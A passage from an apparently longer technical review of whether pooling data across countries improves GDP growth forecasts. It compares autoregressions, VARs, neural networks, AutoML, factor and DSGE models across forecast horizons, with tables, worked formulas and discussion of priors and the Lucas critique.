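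A likely explanation is that US coefficients have changed, in which case using a long US record can make forecasts worse. Foreign data are mostly recent, so adding them also shifts the sample towards the present. Fen and Undavia favour this explanation and point out that models trained without any US data forecast the US about as well as those trained on the full panel. If they are right, part of the apparent benefit of pooling comes from discarding old data. A US-only model estimated on, say, the latest 100 quarters would help separate the two effects, but their results do not include one.

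### Five quarters out of 46

Chance could also be responsible, because the US results depend heavily on very few quarters. Fen and Undavia repeat part of the comparison on the 41 quarters from the end of 2009 to the end of 2019, when the US had no recession. This drops four quarters at the start of the test period and one at the end. Combining the two sets of results shows that those five quarters account for about two-thirds of the AR(2)'s total squared error, with or without pooling, and roughly half of its gain from pooling.

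The lead of pooled AutoML over the US factor model is equally fragile. Averaged over horizons, the difference in MSFE is about 0.6, which adds up to 28 squared percentage points over 46 quarters. One quarter in which the factor model missed by 8 points and AutoML by 6 would account for all of it. The test period begins with the quarter after Lehman Brothers failed, when US GDP had its largest fall of the financial crisis, so misses of that size are quite possible. (Some table captions in the paper start the test period one quarter later, which would leave that quarter out. The regressions on actual growth use all 46.)

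The ranking of the models also changes in the 41 calmer quarters:

| Model | Own-country RMSE | Pooled RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| VAR(1) | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| AR(2) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Recurrent neural network | – | 1.7 |
| Factor model | 1.8 | – |
| DSGE | 1.7 | – |

The pooled AR(2), the smallest model in the study, now beats the pooled network. Fen and Undavia infer from this that the network's advantage comes from recessions and other abrupt changes. They may be right, but the test period contains only one major recession, and a network that forecast 2008 well might not forecast the next one well.

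Pooling itself still helps in these quarters, lowering the AR(2)'s error by 13% and the VAR(1)'s by 21%. This is a point in its favour, since Lyu and colleagues found foreign predictors much less useful in normal times. Coefficients that change over time could explain the VAR(1)'s large gain. High unemployment usually came before a fast recovery after earlier US recessions, so a model estimated on post-war data would have overpredicted growth for years after 2009.

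### Other limits of the test

The test period ends in the first quarter of 2020, just before the pandemic's largest falls in output. This keeps a few extreme quarters from dominating the results, but the comparison can't show how well pooled models forecast during a shock of that size.

Using the 2020 data vintage probably affects the comparison of the models with professional forecasters more than the comparison of pooled and own-country versions of a model, because both versions benefit from the same revised US figures.

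Fen and Undavia do not retrain the network or AutoML after 2008, but they do re-estimate the linear models, which by 2020 use 11 more years of data. This puts the machine-learning models at a disadvantage, so their lead over the linear models could be larger than reported.

The panel is also less varied than its size suggests. The published list for the linear and machine-learning models has 49 entries, one of which is the European Union. Another 25 are countries that belonged to the EU for at least part of the test period. About half of the panel therefore consists of closely linked European economies, whose common shocks lower the effective number of countries. Counting the EU alongside its members matters less, because it adds only one series in 49 and can hardly change the coefficients.

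### A similar test on annual data

*Assessing GDP forecasts from autoregressive models* (Aromí and Bonel, 2021) is the closest thing to an independent check. It uses annual GDP growth for 46 countries, starting in 1950, and forecasts each country with autoregressions of up to 15 lags. The one-year-ahead test covers 2006 to 2019, or 644 forecasts. Only the number of lags varies, so it is a cleaner test of whether larger models gain more. The table shows the one-year-ahead results in percentage points, along with the largest reduction possible from removing estimation error, calculated for a record from 1951 to 2005.

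| Lags | Own-country RMSE | Pooled RMSE | Change from pooling | Largest reduction from removing estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 2.62 | 2.42 | −8% | 6% |
| 10 | 2.83 | 2.38 | −16% | 13% |
| 15 | 3.41 | 2.37 | −30% | 23% |

The gain from pooling rises steadily with the number of lags and stays fairly close to the size predicted from estimation error. These results support the theory much better than the US results do. But most of the gain again comes from offsetting the error that extra lags add to own-country models. A forecaster restricted to own-country data would use one lag and have an RMSE of 2.53. The best pooled model's RMSE is 6% lower, at 2.37. The difference is significant at the 5% level in a test that allows errors to be correlated within countries and within years.

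Pooling makes longer lags worth using, as Aromí and Bonel conclude, but the model may not need to be large. They also try a regression with just three predictors: last year's growth, average growth over roughly the past five years, and average growth over roughly the past fifteen. Pooled, this four-coefficient model has an RMSE of 2.38, practically the same as that of the model with 15 lags. The benefit seems to come from information about the more distant past, however few coefficients the model has.

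A pooled model has only one intercept, so it may need long lags to tell a fast-growing economy from a slow one. Long lags can therefore partly replace country-specific intercepts. The one-lag model cannot make this distinction. Its average gain from pooling was zero, but pooling all 46 countries raised its one-year-ahead error by 7% for advanced economies and lowered it by 6% for emerging ones. Neither change is statistically significant.

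Aromí and Bonel's results are not fully independent of Fen and Undavia's, because most of the countries are the same and both test periods include the financial crisis and stop before the worst of the pandemic. The agreement between them is good evidence that the pattern does not depend on one data set or one forecasting model, but weaker evidence that it will hold in other decades.

### Later comparisons

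*Deep Learning for Multi-Country GDP Prediction* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares model types on a panel of 21 large economies. When the only input was past GDP growth, linear regression was generally at least as accurate as the neural networks, including a recurrent one. With other economic indicators added, the recurrent network generally did better. This suggests that, even with a panel of countries, a flexible model is worthwhile only if the inputs contain more complicated patterns to learn. The evidence is weak, because the test sets cover only the last year or two of each sample.

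A software paper, *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars* (2026), uses a much wider panel, with annual data on GDP and the labour market in 189 countries from 1991 to 2024. One model gives each country its own coefficients and pulls them towards a global average. The alternatives group countries by region or by income. Over 14 one-year-ahead forecasts, the model with country-specific coefficients assigned higher probability to the actual outcomes. Its point forecasts for Poland, the one country the paper examines in detail, were also more accurate for every variable. The comparison doesn't include models estimated on a single country's data, so it supports partial pooling over grouping but doesn't show how much either improves on those models.

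Unlike Fen and Undavia's test, the euro-area study by Babii and colleagues uses the data vintages available at the time and includes the pandemic. Its results for calm periods also differ. In 2016–19, full pooling gave much less accurate nowcasts of euro-area growth than separate regressions did, whereas in Fen and Undavia's test it lowered the AR(2)'s error for the US in the expansion after 2009. The models are too different to compare directly, since Babii and colleagues use dozens of indicators and Fen and Undavia's AR(2) uses only past growth. The results may differ partly because an own-country model with timely monthly indicators is harder to beat than an autoregression fitted to data from the 1950s onwards.

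## How the gain changes with the forecast horizon

A forecast for next quarter depends mostly on how growth responds to its recent values, while one for a year or more ahead depends mostly on the country's average growth rate. Pooling changes the estimates of both, so it can improve forecasts at one horizon and worsen them at another.

### From slope errors to errors in mean growth

Consider an AR(1) with persistence $\beta$ and mean growth $\mu$. Its forecast for $k$ quarters ahead is

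$$\hat y_{t+k} = \mu + \beta^k(y_t - \mu)$$

If $\beta = 0.3$ and growth is 2 points below its mean, the model predicts that growth will be 0.6 points below the mean next quarter, 0.18 points below it in the following quarter, and almost at the mean after that.

Differentiating the formula shows how small errors in the two estimates change the forecast:

$$k\beta^{k-1}(y_t-\mu)(\hat\beta-\beta) + (1-\beta^k)(\hat\mu-\mu)$$

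The table gives the two multipliers for $\beta = 0.3$. Its last three columns show the resulting addition to the MSFE when the shock variance is 1, the forecaster has 100 quarters of data and growth is at a typical distance from its mean.

| Quarters ahead | Slope multiplier $k\beta^{k-1}$ | Mean multiplier $1-\beta^k$ | MSFE from slope error | MSFE from mean error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
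| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.0036 | 0.0169 | 0.0205 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.0007 | 0.0193 | 0.0200 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0201 | 0.0202 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.0000 | 0.0203 | 0.0203 |

Estimation error adds about the same amount to the MSFE at every horizon, but its source changes. Errors in the estimated slope and mean contribute equally at one quarter, and by four quarters almost all of the contribution comes from the mean. A deep recession raises the slope's share only at short horizons. When growth is three standard deviations from its mean, slope error adds 0.09 to the MSFE one quarter ahead but almost nothing at five quarters.

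Slope errors fade this quickly only when persistence is low. With $\beta = 0.9$, the slope multiplier rises to almost 4 at nine or ten quarters and then falls. GDP growth is much less persistent, but the unemployment rate can be nearly that persistent, so slope errors may matter for longer in a model that includes unemployment.

Differences between countries pass through the same two multipliers. The horizon therefore doesn't affect whether pooling the slope or pooling the mean is worthwhile by itself. With 100 quarters and many independent countries, pooling the slope helps if it varies across countries with a standard deviation below about 0.10, and pooling the mean helps if the standard deviation of mean growth is below about 0.14. What the horizon changes is how much each of them counts. Two cases show how this can reverse the overall result:

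| Spread of slopes | Spread of means | Error added by pooling, 1 quarter | 5 quarters | Own-country estimation, either horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

When countries have similar dynamics but different average growth rates, pooling improves forecasts one quarter ahead and worsens them five quarters ahead. The pattern reverses when countries have similar average growth rates but different dynamics. A model with a separate intercept for each country and shared slopes avoids the five-quarter loss in the first case, but it can gain only from more accurate slope estimates, and that gain is close to zero at five quarters.

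### Iterated and direct forecasts

These calculations apply to iterated forecasts, which feed each forecast back into the model. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon. For $\beta = 0.3$, the true coefficient in the five-quarter regression is 0.002. With 100 quarters of data, the standard error of the estimated coefficient is about 0.004 for the iterated forecast and about 0.11 for the direct one. Slope error therefore adds 0.013 to the direct forecast's MSFE at five quarters, compared with practically nothing for the iterated forecast.

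Pooling slopes can therefore remain valuable at long horizons if the forecasts are direct. Forecasters accept the extra noise in direct forecasts because iterating repeats any mistake in the model. If growth doesn't follow an AR(1), powers of $\beta$ may predict growth a year ahead poorly, even if $\beta$ is estimated precisely.

Fen and Undavia use direct forecasts for their machine-learning models. AutoML fits a new model for each horizon, and the neural network has a separate output for each. Their VARs have an equation only for GDP, which suggests that those forecasts are also direct, since iterating would require forecasts of consumption and unemployment too.

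### US results by horizon

The earlier comparison of Fen and Undavia's models averaged over five horizons. The full results, as RMSEs in percentage points for US GDP growth, are:

| Model | Data | 1 quarter | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2) | US | 2.53 | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.13 |
| AR(2) | Pooled | 2.57 | 2.62 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| VAR(4) | US | 2.99 | 3.03 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
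| VAR(4) | Pooled | 2.37 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Neural network | US | 3.46 | 3.37 | 3.01 | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Neural network | Pooled | 2.35 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.60 |
| AutoML | US | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.71 | 2.45 | 2.92 |
| AutoML | Pooled | 1.97 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Factor model | US | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 2.86 |
| DSGE with priors | US | 2.79 | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.80 | 2.71 |

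For the four models with both versions, pooling changes the RMSE as follows:

| Model | 1 quarter | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(2) | +2% | −9% | −12% | −13% | −13% |
| VAR(4) | −21% | −17% | −17% | −15% | −15% |
| Neural network | −32% | −25% | −17% | −19% | −21% |
| AutoML | −18% | −10% | −4% | +7% | −11% |

Pooling helps the AR(2) more as the horizon lengthens, but it helps the VAR(4) and the network most at one quarter. Model size may explain the difference. The AR(2) has only two slopes to estimate, compared with twelve in the VAR(4), so pooling has little slope error to remove, and the AR(2)'s intercept matters more at longer horizons.

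The AR(2)'s gain probably grows with the horizon more because of old US data than because of a shortage of data. US GDP per person grew by 2.5% a year from 1961 to 1990 but by only 1.5% from 1991 to 2017 (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019, *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*). A model estimated on data from 1951 onwards will tend to overestimate mean growth after 2008, and that error affects forecasts more at longer horizons.

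Fen and Undavia's separate test on quarters without a recession supports this explanation. Pooling lowers the AR(2)'s RMSE from 1.7 to 1.6 at one quarter and from 1.9 to 1.5 at five. The VAR(1)'s gain also grows with the horizon, as its RMSE falls from 2.3 to 2.1 at one quarter and from 3.0 to 2.2 at five. If the pooled AR(2) forecast had no bias, a US mean growth rate about 1.2 points too high would be enough to produce the AR(2)'s whole gap at five quarters.

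The pattern disappears when Fen and Undavia forecast every country instead of only the US. The AR(2) then gains about 7% at every horizon, as one would expect if estimation error worsened forecasts by roughly the same amount at each. The VAR(1)'s gain shrinks from 6% at one quarter to 3% at five. Most of these countries have short, recent records, so they have few old observations to distort the mean.

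AutoML's results are the hardest to interpret. With pooled data, the software selected boosted decision trees for the first three horizons, a random forest for the fourth and a neural network for the fifth. Pooling does worse than US-only data at four quarters, mainly because the US-only result is unusually good there. The US-only error falls from 2.71 at three quarters to 2.45 at four, then rises to 2.92 at five. Nothing about the economy makes growth easier to predict four quarters ahead than three, so luck or the choice of model is the more likely explanation.

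### The best model with and without pooling

The next table compares the most accurate pooled model at each horizon with the most accurate one estimated on US data alone.

| Quarters ahead | Best pooled model | RMSE | Best US-only model | RMSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AutoML | 1.97 | Factor model | 2.24 | −12% |
| 2 | AutoML | 2.32 | Factor model | 2.48 | −6% |
| 3 | Neural network | 2.50 | Factor model | 2.50 | 0% |
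| 4 | Neural network, AutoML | 2.62 | AutoML | 2.45 | +7% |
| 5 | Neural network | 2.60 | DSGE with priors | 2.71 | −4% |

Pooling clearly helps only when forecasting the next two quarters. Fen and Undavia correctly report that pooled AutoML beats every economic model at all horizons except three quarters, but their comparison excludes the US-only version of AutoML, which beats the pooled version at four quarters.

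Both sides of the table benefit from hindsight in the choice of model. Pooled AutoML, if chosen in advance, would have had an RMSE 12% below the factor model's at one quarter, 6% below at two, 4% above at three, 2% below at four and 9% below at five. With only 46 quarters of data, differences of a few percent at the longer horizons are weak evidence. Five-quarter forecasts made in successive quarters are affected by most of the same future shocks, and only nine non-overlapping ones fit in the test period.

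In the quarters without a recession, the best pooled and US-only models are almost equally accurate. Fen and Undavia report an RMSE of 1.6 for both at the first three horizons, rounded to one decimal place. At four quarters, the pooled AR(2) has an RMSE of 1.5, compared with 1.6 for the best US-only model, and at five it ties with the DSGE model. But this test doesn't include AutoML, which had the largest advantage at short horizons in the full period.

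### Professional forecasters

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, offers a harder benchmark. Its respondents combine models with judgement and can use many more series than the three in the pooled machine-learning models. The median response had these RMSEs over the same test period:

| | 1 quarter | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
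| Survey median | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.36 | 2.46 | 2.65 |
| Best pooled model | 1.97 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.60 |

The survey beats the best pooled model by 6 to 9% through four quarters and trails it by 2% at five. The models had the advantage of revised data, which probably helps most at short horizons, where the latest growth figures affect the forecast most. In the AR(1) example, a one-point error in the latest figure moves the next quarter's forecast by 0.3 points and the five-quarter forecast by 0.002. The survey's lead at short horizons is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

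The survey is slightly less accurate than the pooled network at five quarters, apparently because it overestimates average growth. Its forecasts were too high by an average of 0.33 points at one quarter and 0.90 at five, compared with 0.64 for the network at five. Removing each forecast's average error would lower the five-quarter RMSE to 2.49 for the survey and 2.52 for the network, making the survey more accurate again.

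Fen and Undavia also regress actual growth on the survey and AutoML forecasts together. The two forecasts explain 53% of the variation in growth at a horizon of one quarter, 27% at four quarters and 3% at five. The AutoML forecast adds significant information to the survey forecast only at the one-quarter horizon.

So little of the variation in growth is predictable five quarters ahead that accuracy depends mainly on how close a forecast is to the average growth rate. Fen and Undavia's regression results imply that growth in the test period had a standard deviation of 2.53 points. Someone who knew the period's average growth rate in advance and predicted it every quarter would therefore have had an RMSE of 2.53, lower than that of the survey or any model at that horizon. A constant forecast that missed the average by 0.6 points would have had an RMSE of 2.60, the same as the pooled network's.

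### Forecasting the next decade

Over ten years, current conditions hardly matter, and the forecaster has to predict average growth itself. The obvious own-country forecast is that the country will keep growing as it has recently. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, tested how well past growth predicts future growth, using GDP per person in up to 142 countries since 1950. The correlation between a country's growth in one decade and in a later one is low, and it falls as the decades get further apart:

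| Decades compared | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade between them | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades between them | −0.02 to 0.15 |

A simple regression for the 2000s predicts growth of 2.3% plus 0.2 times growth in the 1990s. A country that grew at 6% in the 1990s gets a forecast of 3.5%, and one that didn't grow at all gets 2.3%. All countries share the regression's two coefficients, but the result resembles partial pooling of their mean growth rates, with a weight of about 0.2 on each country's own past. In other decades the weight was as high as 0.38.

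The correlations also show what pooling can achieve. Suppose growth has the same average and variance $V$ across countries in both decades, and growth in one decade has correlation $r$ with growth in the other. The table uses $r = 0.3$ and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, about the historical spread according to Pritchett and Summers.

| Forecast for the next decade | MSFE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
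| The country's own past growth | $2V(1-r)$ | 2.4 |
| The average of all countries | $V$ | 2.0 |
| The best mix of the two | $V(1-r^2)$ | 1.9 |

Forecasting that every country will grow at the overall average rate gives a lower error than extrapolating each country's own record. The best mix of the two is only slightly more accurate than the average alone, and still misses by about 2 percentage points a year. Pooling avoids the large error from extrapolation here, but it leaves most of the differences between countries' future growth rates unexplained.

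A longer record helps less than one might expect. If every country had a fixed mean growth rate and decades differed from it only by chance, growth in the 1960s would predict growth in the 1990s as well as it predicted growth in the 1970s. Instead, the correlations fall as the decades get further apart. Twenty-year averages are not clearly better predictors, with coefficients between 0.22 and 0.49 for the following twenty years. The usual argument for giving more weight to a country's own mean as its record lengthens depends on that mean being constant.

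For fast-growing countries, the regression's forecast can be far below an extrapolation of past growth. China's GDP per person grew by 9.7% a year in the 2000s. With a term for initial income added, Pritchett and Summers's regression predicted 5.0% a year for 2013–23 and 3.3% for 2023–33. At those rates, total Chinese GDP would reach $21 trillion in 2033, compared with $60 trillion if the earlier growth rate continued.

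A single coefficient for all countries may be too simple. When Pritchett and Summers allowed fast and slow growers to differ, the average coefficient on past growth was 0.44 for countries above the mean and 0.07 for those below it, so booms lasted longer than slumps. Even with the higher coefficient, they forecast growth of only about 5% a year for China over the following decade.

Extrapolation can look very successful for a country whose growth is near the average. Pritchett and Summers show that extending Denmark's growth rate from around 1910, 1.9% a year, would have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1%. But 1.9% is also close to the long-run average for all countries, so a pooled forecast would have been nearly the same.

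Professional forecasters tend to put too much weight on a country's recent growth. In the 2013 forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 2014–18, an extra point of past growth raised the forecast by 0.48 points. Pritchett and Summers found that it had raised actual growth by only 0.26 points in an earlier period of similar length. Ho and Mauro (2014), in *Growth*, found that the IMF's forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and more so at longer horizons, as the US survey's were. The IMF (2019) reported that forecasts of world growth made ten years earlier had been too high in every year from 2008 to 2018 except 2010. Moving each country's forecast towards a common average cannot correct this optimism when the average is also too high.

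### Fifty and a hundred years ahead

Müller and colleagues separate these two problems in a model of GDP per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They first filter out movements shorter than about 15 years, then write the logarithm of country $i$'s GDP per person as

$$y_{it} = f_t + c_{it}$$

Here $f_t$ is a global factor tied closely to income in the rich countries of the OECD, and $c_{it}$ is the country's gap from that factor. The gaps drift back towards a common level very slowly. For the median country, the correlation between its current and future gap takes 233 years to fall to one half. Each country has its own speed of adjustment, but a hierarchical prior pulls these speeds towards a common distribution, so the pooling is partial.

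Comparing the pooled model's forecasts with those from the same model without other countries' data shows what pooling adds. The two sets are similar for Denmark and Ecuador but differ greatly for countries with unusual histories. With only a country's own data, the median forecast is that South Korean GDP per person will be more than six times the US level in a century and that the Central African Republic's economy will continue to contract. The pooled model moves both forecasts back towards the global path and gives narrower prediction intervals for most countries.

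A narrower interval is an improvement only if it still contains the outcome as often as it should. Müller and colleagues checked this by estimating the pooled model on data up to 1977, 1987 and 1997 and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. If the forecasts were accurate about uncertainty, about a quarter of countries should fall in the lowest quarter of their predicted range. For the forecasts from 1977, between 46% and 57% did, depending on the horizon, so the model had been too optimistic about countries' positions relative to the global factor. The shares were 27% to 30% for the forecasts from 1987 and 12% for those from 1997, and formal tests found no clear problem for either year. Müller and colleagues didn't run the same check on the own-country forecasts, so there is no direct evidence that pooling made the intervals more reliable.

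Simple models can also produce reliable intervals at long horizons. Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that intervals from an AR(1) were reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead for variables without a lasting trend in their level. But a reliable interval can be too wide to be useful, and pooling could help by narrowing it.

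Pooling can do little to reduce uncertainty about the global factor, because the data for all 113 countries cover the same century. The model's median forecast is for the factor to grow by 1.9% a year over the next hundred years, with a 67% interval from 0.9% to 2.7%. Over a century, income would multiply by about 2.5 at the lower rate and about 14 at the higher rate. The journal version, *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (2022), also concludes that pooling narrows the forecast intervals but leaves them very wide at a hundred-year horizon.

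The width of that interval depends partly on an assumption about how much the factor's underlying growth rate varies over time. The data contain so little information about this variation that the estimate of it stays close to the prior. The interval narrows to between 1.3% and 2.6% when Müller and colleagues halve the assumed variability, and widens to between 0.5% and 2.9% when they raise it by 50%.

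## Pooling in structural models

Reduced-form coefficients combine the effects of household behaviour, technology and economic policy, so a difference in policy alone can give two countries different coefficients. Structural models have separate parameters for each of these. In principle, a forecaster can share the parameters that countries have in common and estimate the rest country by country.

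### The Smets–Wouters model

Smets and Wouters (2007), in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*, estimated the structural model that Fen and Undavia later fitted to data pooled across countries. In the model, households decide how much to consume, work and invest. Firms hire workers, rent capital and set prices. Unions set wages, and the central bank sets the interest rate. Households, unions and firms look ahead, and their expectations match the model's forecasts.

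Several frictions slow the economy's response to shocks. Each quarter, a firm has a fixed probability of being unable to choose a new price, in which case it adjusts its old price using a mix of last quarter's inflation and the long-run average rate (indexation). Wages follow the same pattern. Households also prefer to keep consumption close to its recent level, changing the pace of investment is costly, and using capital more intensively becomes increasingly expensive.

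Seven kinds of shock drive the model. They affect productivity, the efficiency of investment, the risk premium on assets, government and foreign spending, firms' price mark-ups, wage mark-ups and monetary policy. Smets and Wouters used seven quarterly US series: growth in GDP, consumption, investment and real wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate.

The central bank follows a Taylor rule, which links its interest rate $r_t$ to inflation $\pi_t$ and to the output gap $g_t$, the difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if prices and wages were flexible:

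$$r_t = \rho r_{t-1} + (1-\rho)(r_\pi \pi_t + r_y g_t) + r_{\Delta y}(g_t - g_{t-1}) + \varepsilon^r_t$$

McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, count 59 parameters in the model and estimate 36 of them. Like Smets and Wouters, they fix five in advance, including a depreciation rate of 2.5% a quarter. The other 18 follow from these.

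### Adding up the likelihoods

For any set of parameter values $\theta$, economists solve for the behaviour of households and firms and approximate the result around the economy's long-run growth path. This gives a linear system:

$$z_t = d(\theta) + T(\theta)z_{t-1} + H(\theta)\varsigma_t, \qquad x_t = Zz_t$$

Here $z_t$ holds all the model's variables, including unobserved ones such as productivity, $x_t$ holds the observed series and $\varsigma_t$ holds the shocks. An algorithm called the Kalman filter goes through a country's data one quarter at a time. It forecasts the next observation, then uses the error to update its estimate of the unobserved variables. If $v_{it}$ is the forecast error for country $i$ and $F_{it}$ is the covariance matrix that the model implies for it, the log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

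$$\ell_i(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_t\big(\log|F_{it}| + v_{it}'F_{it}^{-1}v_{it}\big)$$

Maximum likelihood chooses the $\theta$ with the highest value. To pool the model fully, the forecaster maximises the sum over countries:

$$\tilde\theta = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$$

The parameters are the same everywhere, but each country has its own unobserved variables, so France can be in recession while Spain is booming.

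This sum treats countries as independent, so a global recession counts as separate evidence from each. Sharing the sizes of shocks also gives volatile countries extra influence, as in pooled least squares. The likelihood depends on how well the model forecasts all seven series, whereas Fen and Undavia score only the GDP forecasts.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one policy can break down under another, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Part of the problem appears even without any role for expectations. Suppose that growth, measured from its average, depends on its last value and on the interest rate, and that the central bank responds to past growth:

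$$y_t = ay_{t-1} - br_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad r_t = cy_{t-1}$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y_t = (a - bc)\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Suppose two countries both have $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.5$ and differ only in their central bank's $c$, which is 0.2 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Growth then has a persistence of 0.5 in the first country and 0.2 in the second, but a pooled AR(1) would give both the same slope. A structural model can use the same $a$ and $b$ for both countries and estimate $c$ separately for each.

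Lucas's own argument goes further, since $a$ and $b$ may also depend on what people expect the central bank to do. DSGE models therefore start from preferences and technology, which their users assume do not change with policy. These can still differ across countries. Capital's share of production depends on a country's industries, for example, and the frequency of wage changes depends on its labour laws.

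Seven of the 36 estimated parameters describe monetary policy: four in the Taylor rule, two for shocks to the rule, and the long-run inflation rate. Letting these seven differ across 27 countries while sharing the other 29 parameters would require 218 estimates, compared with 36 for full pooling and 972 for separate models. Fen and Undavia shared all 36 parameters, including those in the Taylor rule.

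Some evidence suggests that large economies are alike in these respects. Smets and Wouters also estimated a model of this type for the US and the euro area over 1974–2002. *Comparing shocks and frictions in US and euro area business cycles* concludes that the shocks, their effects and the central banks' responses are all "remarkably similar". But both economies are large and rich, and euro-area averages conceal differences between member countries.

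In US data, Smets and Wouters found that most structural parameters were stable between 1966–79 and 1984–2004. The sizes of the shocks changed most, and monetary policy responded less to output in the later period. If countries differ in the same ways as these two periods, a forecaster who wants to relax full pooling should start by letting shock sizes and the monetary policy parameters vary by country.

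### Forecasts from 27 countries

Fen and Undavia estimated the model by maximum likelihood, once on US data and once on a panel of 27 countries (their published list has 28 names). The table shows RMSEs for US GDP growth in percentage points. The significance levels are for the difference between the two maximum likelihood versions. The last column shows the original Bayesian version, which uses only US data.

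| Quarters ahead | US data, likelihood | Pooled, likelihood | Change from pooling | Significance level | US data, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 3.05 | −20% | 1% | 2.79 |
| 2 | 4.36 | 3.28 | −25% | 1% | 2.95 |
| 3 | 4.49 | 3.28 | −27% | 1% | 2.89 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 3.22 | −28% | 5% | 2.80 |
| 5 | 4.20 | 3.16 | −25% | 10% | 2.71 |

Pooling lowers the error at every horizon, but the US-only likelihood version it improves on is very inaccurate. A constant forecast at the period's average growth rate would have had an RMSE of 2.53, far lower than that version's. The Bayesian version beats both likelihood versions at every horizon. The pooled version's RMSE is 9% higher than the Bayesian version's at one quarter and 17% higher at five quarters.

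For this reason, Fen and Undavia leave the likelihood versions out of their main ranking. They chose maximum likelihood to keep the DSGE test comparable with their tests of other models. That is a reasonable way to measure how adding data affects a given method, but a forecaster who already has the Bayesian model would gain nothing by replacing it with the pooled one.

The pooled model's forecasts are too high by an average of 1.65 to 1.93 points, depending on the horizon, and this bias accounts for 27 to 35% of the MSFE. Without it, the RMSE would be between 2.5 and 2.7, about the same as for the pooled AR(2).

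McDonald and Shalizi found a similar problem in a version estimated on US data alone. Its forecasts reacted late to the 2009 recession and underestimated its depth. Ten years later, they still showed a stronger recovery than occurred. The model assumes a fixed long-run growth path, however many countries are in the data, so after a deep recession it tends to predict unusually fast growth back towards that path.

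*Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting research, also links the accuracy of DSGE forecasts to how well a model captures slow-moving trends. It reports that adding a financial sector improved on the Smets–Wouters forecasts, especially during the Great Recession. Changing the equations may therefore improve these models' forecasts more than adding data from other countries.

DSGE forecasts may also be weak because growth has become harder to predict. Edge and Gürkaynak suggested in 2010 that central banks were offsetting the fluctuations that a good model would otherwise forecast. This could explain why no model does well, but not why the pooled DSGE model does worse than a pooled AR(2) in the same quarters.

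### Priors as a substitute for data

A prior distribution describes which parameter values the economist considers plausible before estimation. Bayesian estimation adds its logarithm to the log-likelihood:

$$\log p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \ell(\theta) + \log p(\theta) + \text{constant}$$

A prior on a structural model's parameters pulls the estimates towards the prior's centre, much as empirical Bayes pulls a country's coefficients towards the panel average. But the economist takes the prior's centre from earlier research instead of estimating it from other countries.

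In the earlier example with standardised predictors, a coefficient estimated from $T$ quarters has a variance of about $1/T$, so a normal prior with standard deviation $s$ adds as much information as $1/s^2$ extra quarters of data. With $s = 0.1$, that is 100 quarters, or 25 years.

One can do a similar calculation for the actual model. Smets and Wouters used 156 quarters of data and published the prior and posterior distribution of each parameter. If both are roughly normal, the amount by which the data narrowed the distribution shows how many quarters the prior was worth:

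| Parameter | Prior mean | Prior s.d. | Posterior mean | Value of prior, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of production | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 16 |
| Probability that a firm cannot choose a new price | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 67 |
| Labour-supply parameter | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.83 | 210 |
| Wage indexation | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 300 |

The prior counted for about twice as much as 39 years of US data in estimating wage indexation, but it hardly mattered for capital's share. Smets and Wouters also increased the prior standard deviations of the behavioural parameters by 50%, which cuts the weight of each prior by more than half. The estimates remained very similar overall, so they depend little on the strength of the priors.

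The economic restrictions in a DSGE model also reduce estimation error, but statistical priors can have much the same effect. Smets and Wouters compared models by their marginal likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts each quarter from the ones before. The log marginal likelihood was −906 for the DSGE model, −907 for a Bayesian VAR(4) and −1,131 for an unrestricted VAR(4). In a separate forecasting test on 1990–2004, the DSGE model was about as accurate as the Bayesian VAR one quarter ahead and considerably more accurate at longer horizons, up to three years.

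The priors predate Fen and Undavia's test period, so hindsight about those quarters cannot explain the Bayesian version's lead. But the priors draw on earlier studies, including estimates from US data, which gives the Bayesian version an advantage over maximum likelihood on the US series alone. A forecaster can use those studies without collecting a dozen series from each of 27 countries.

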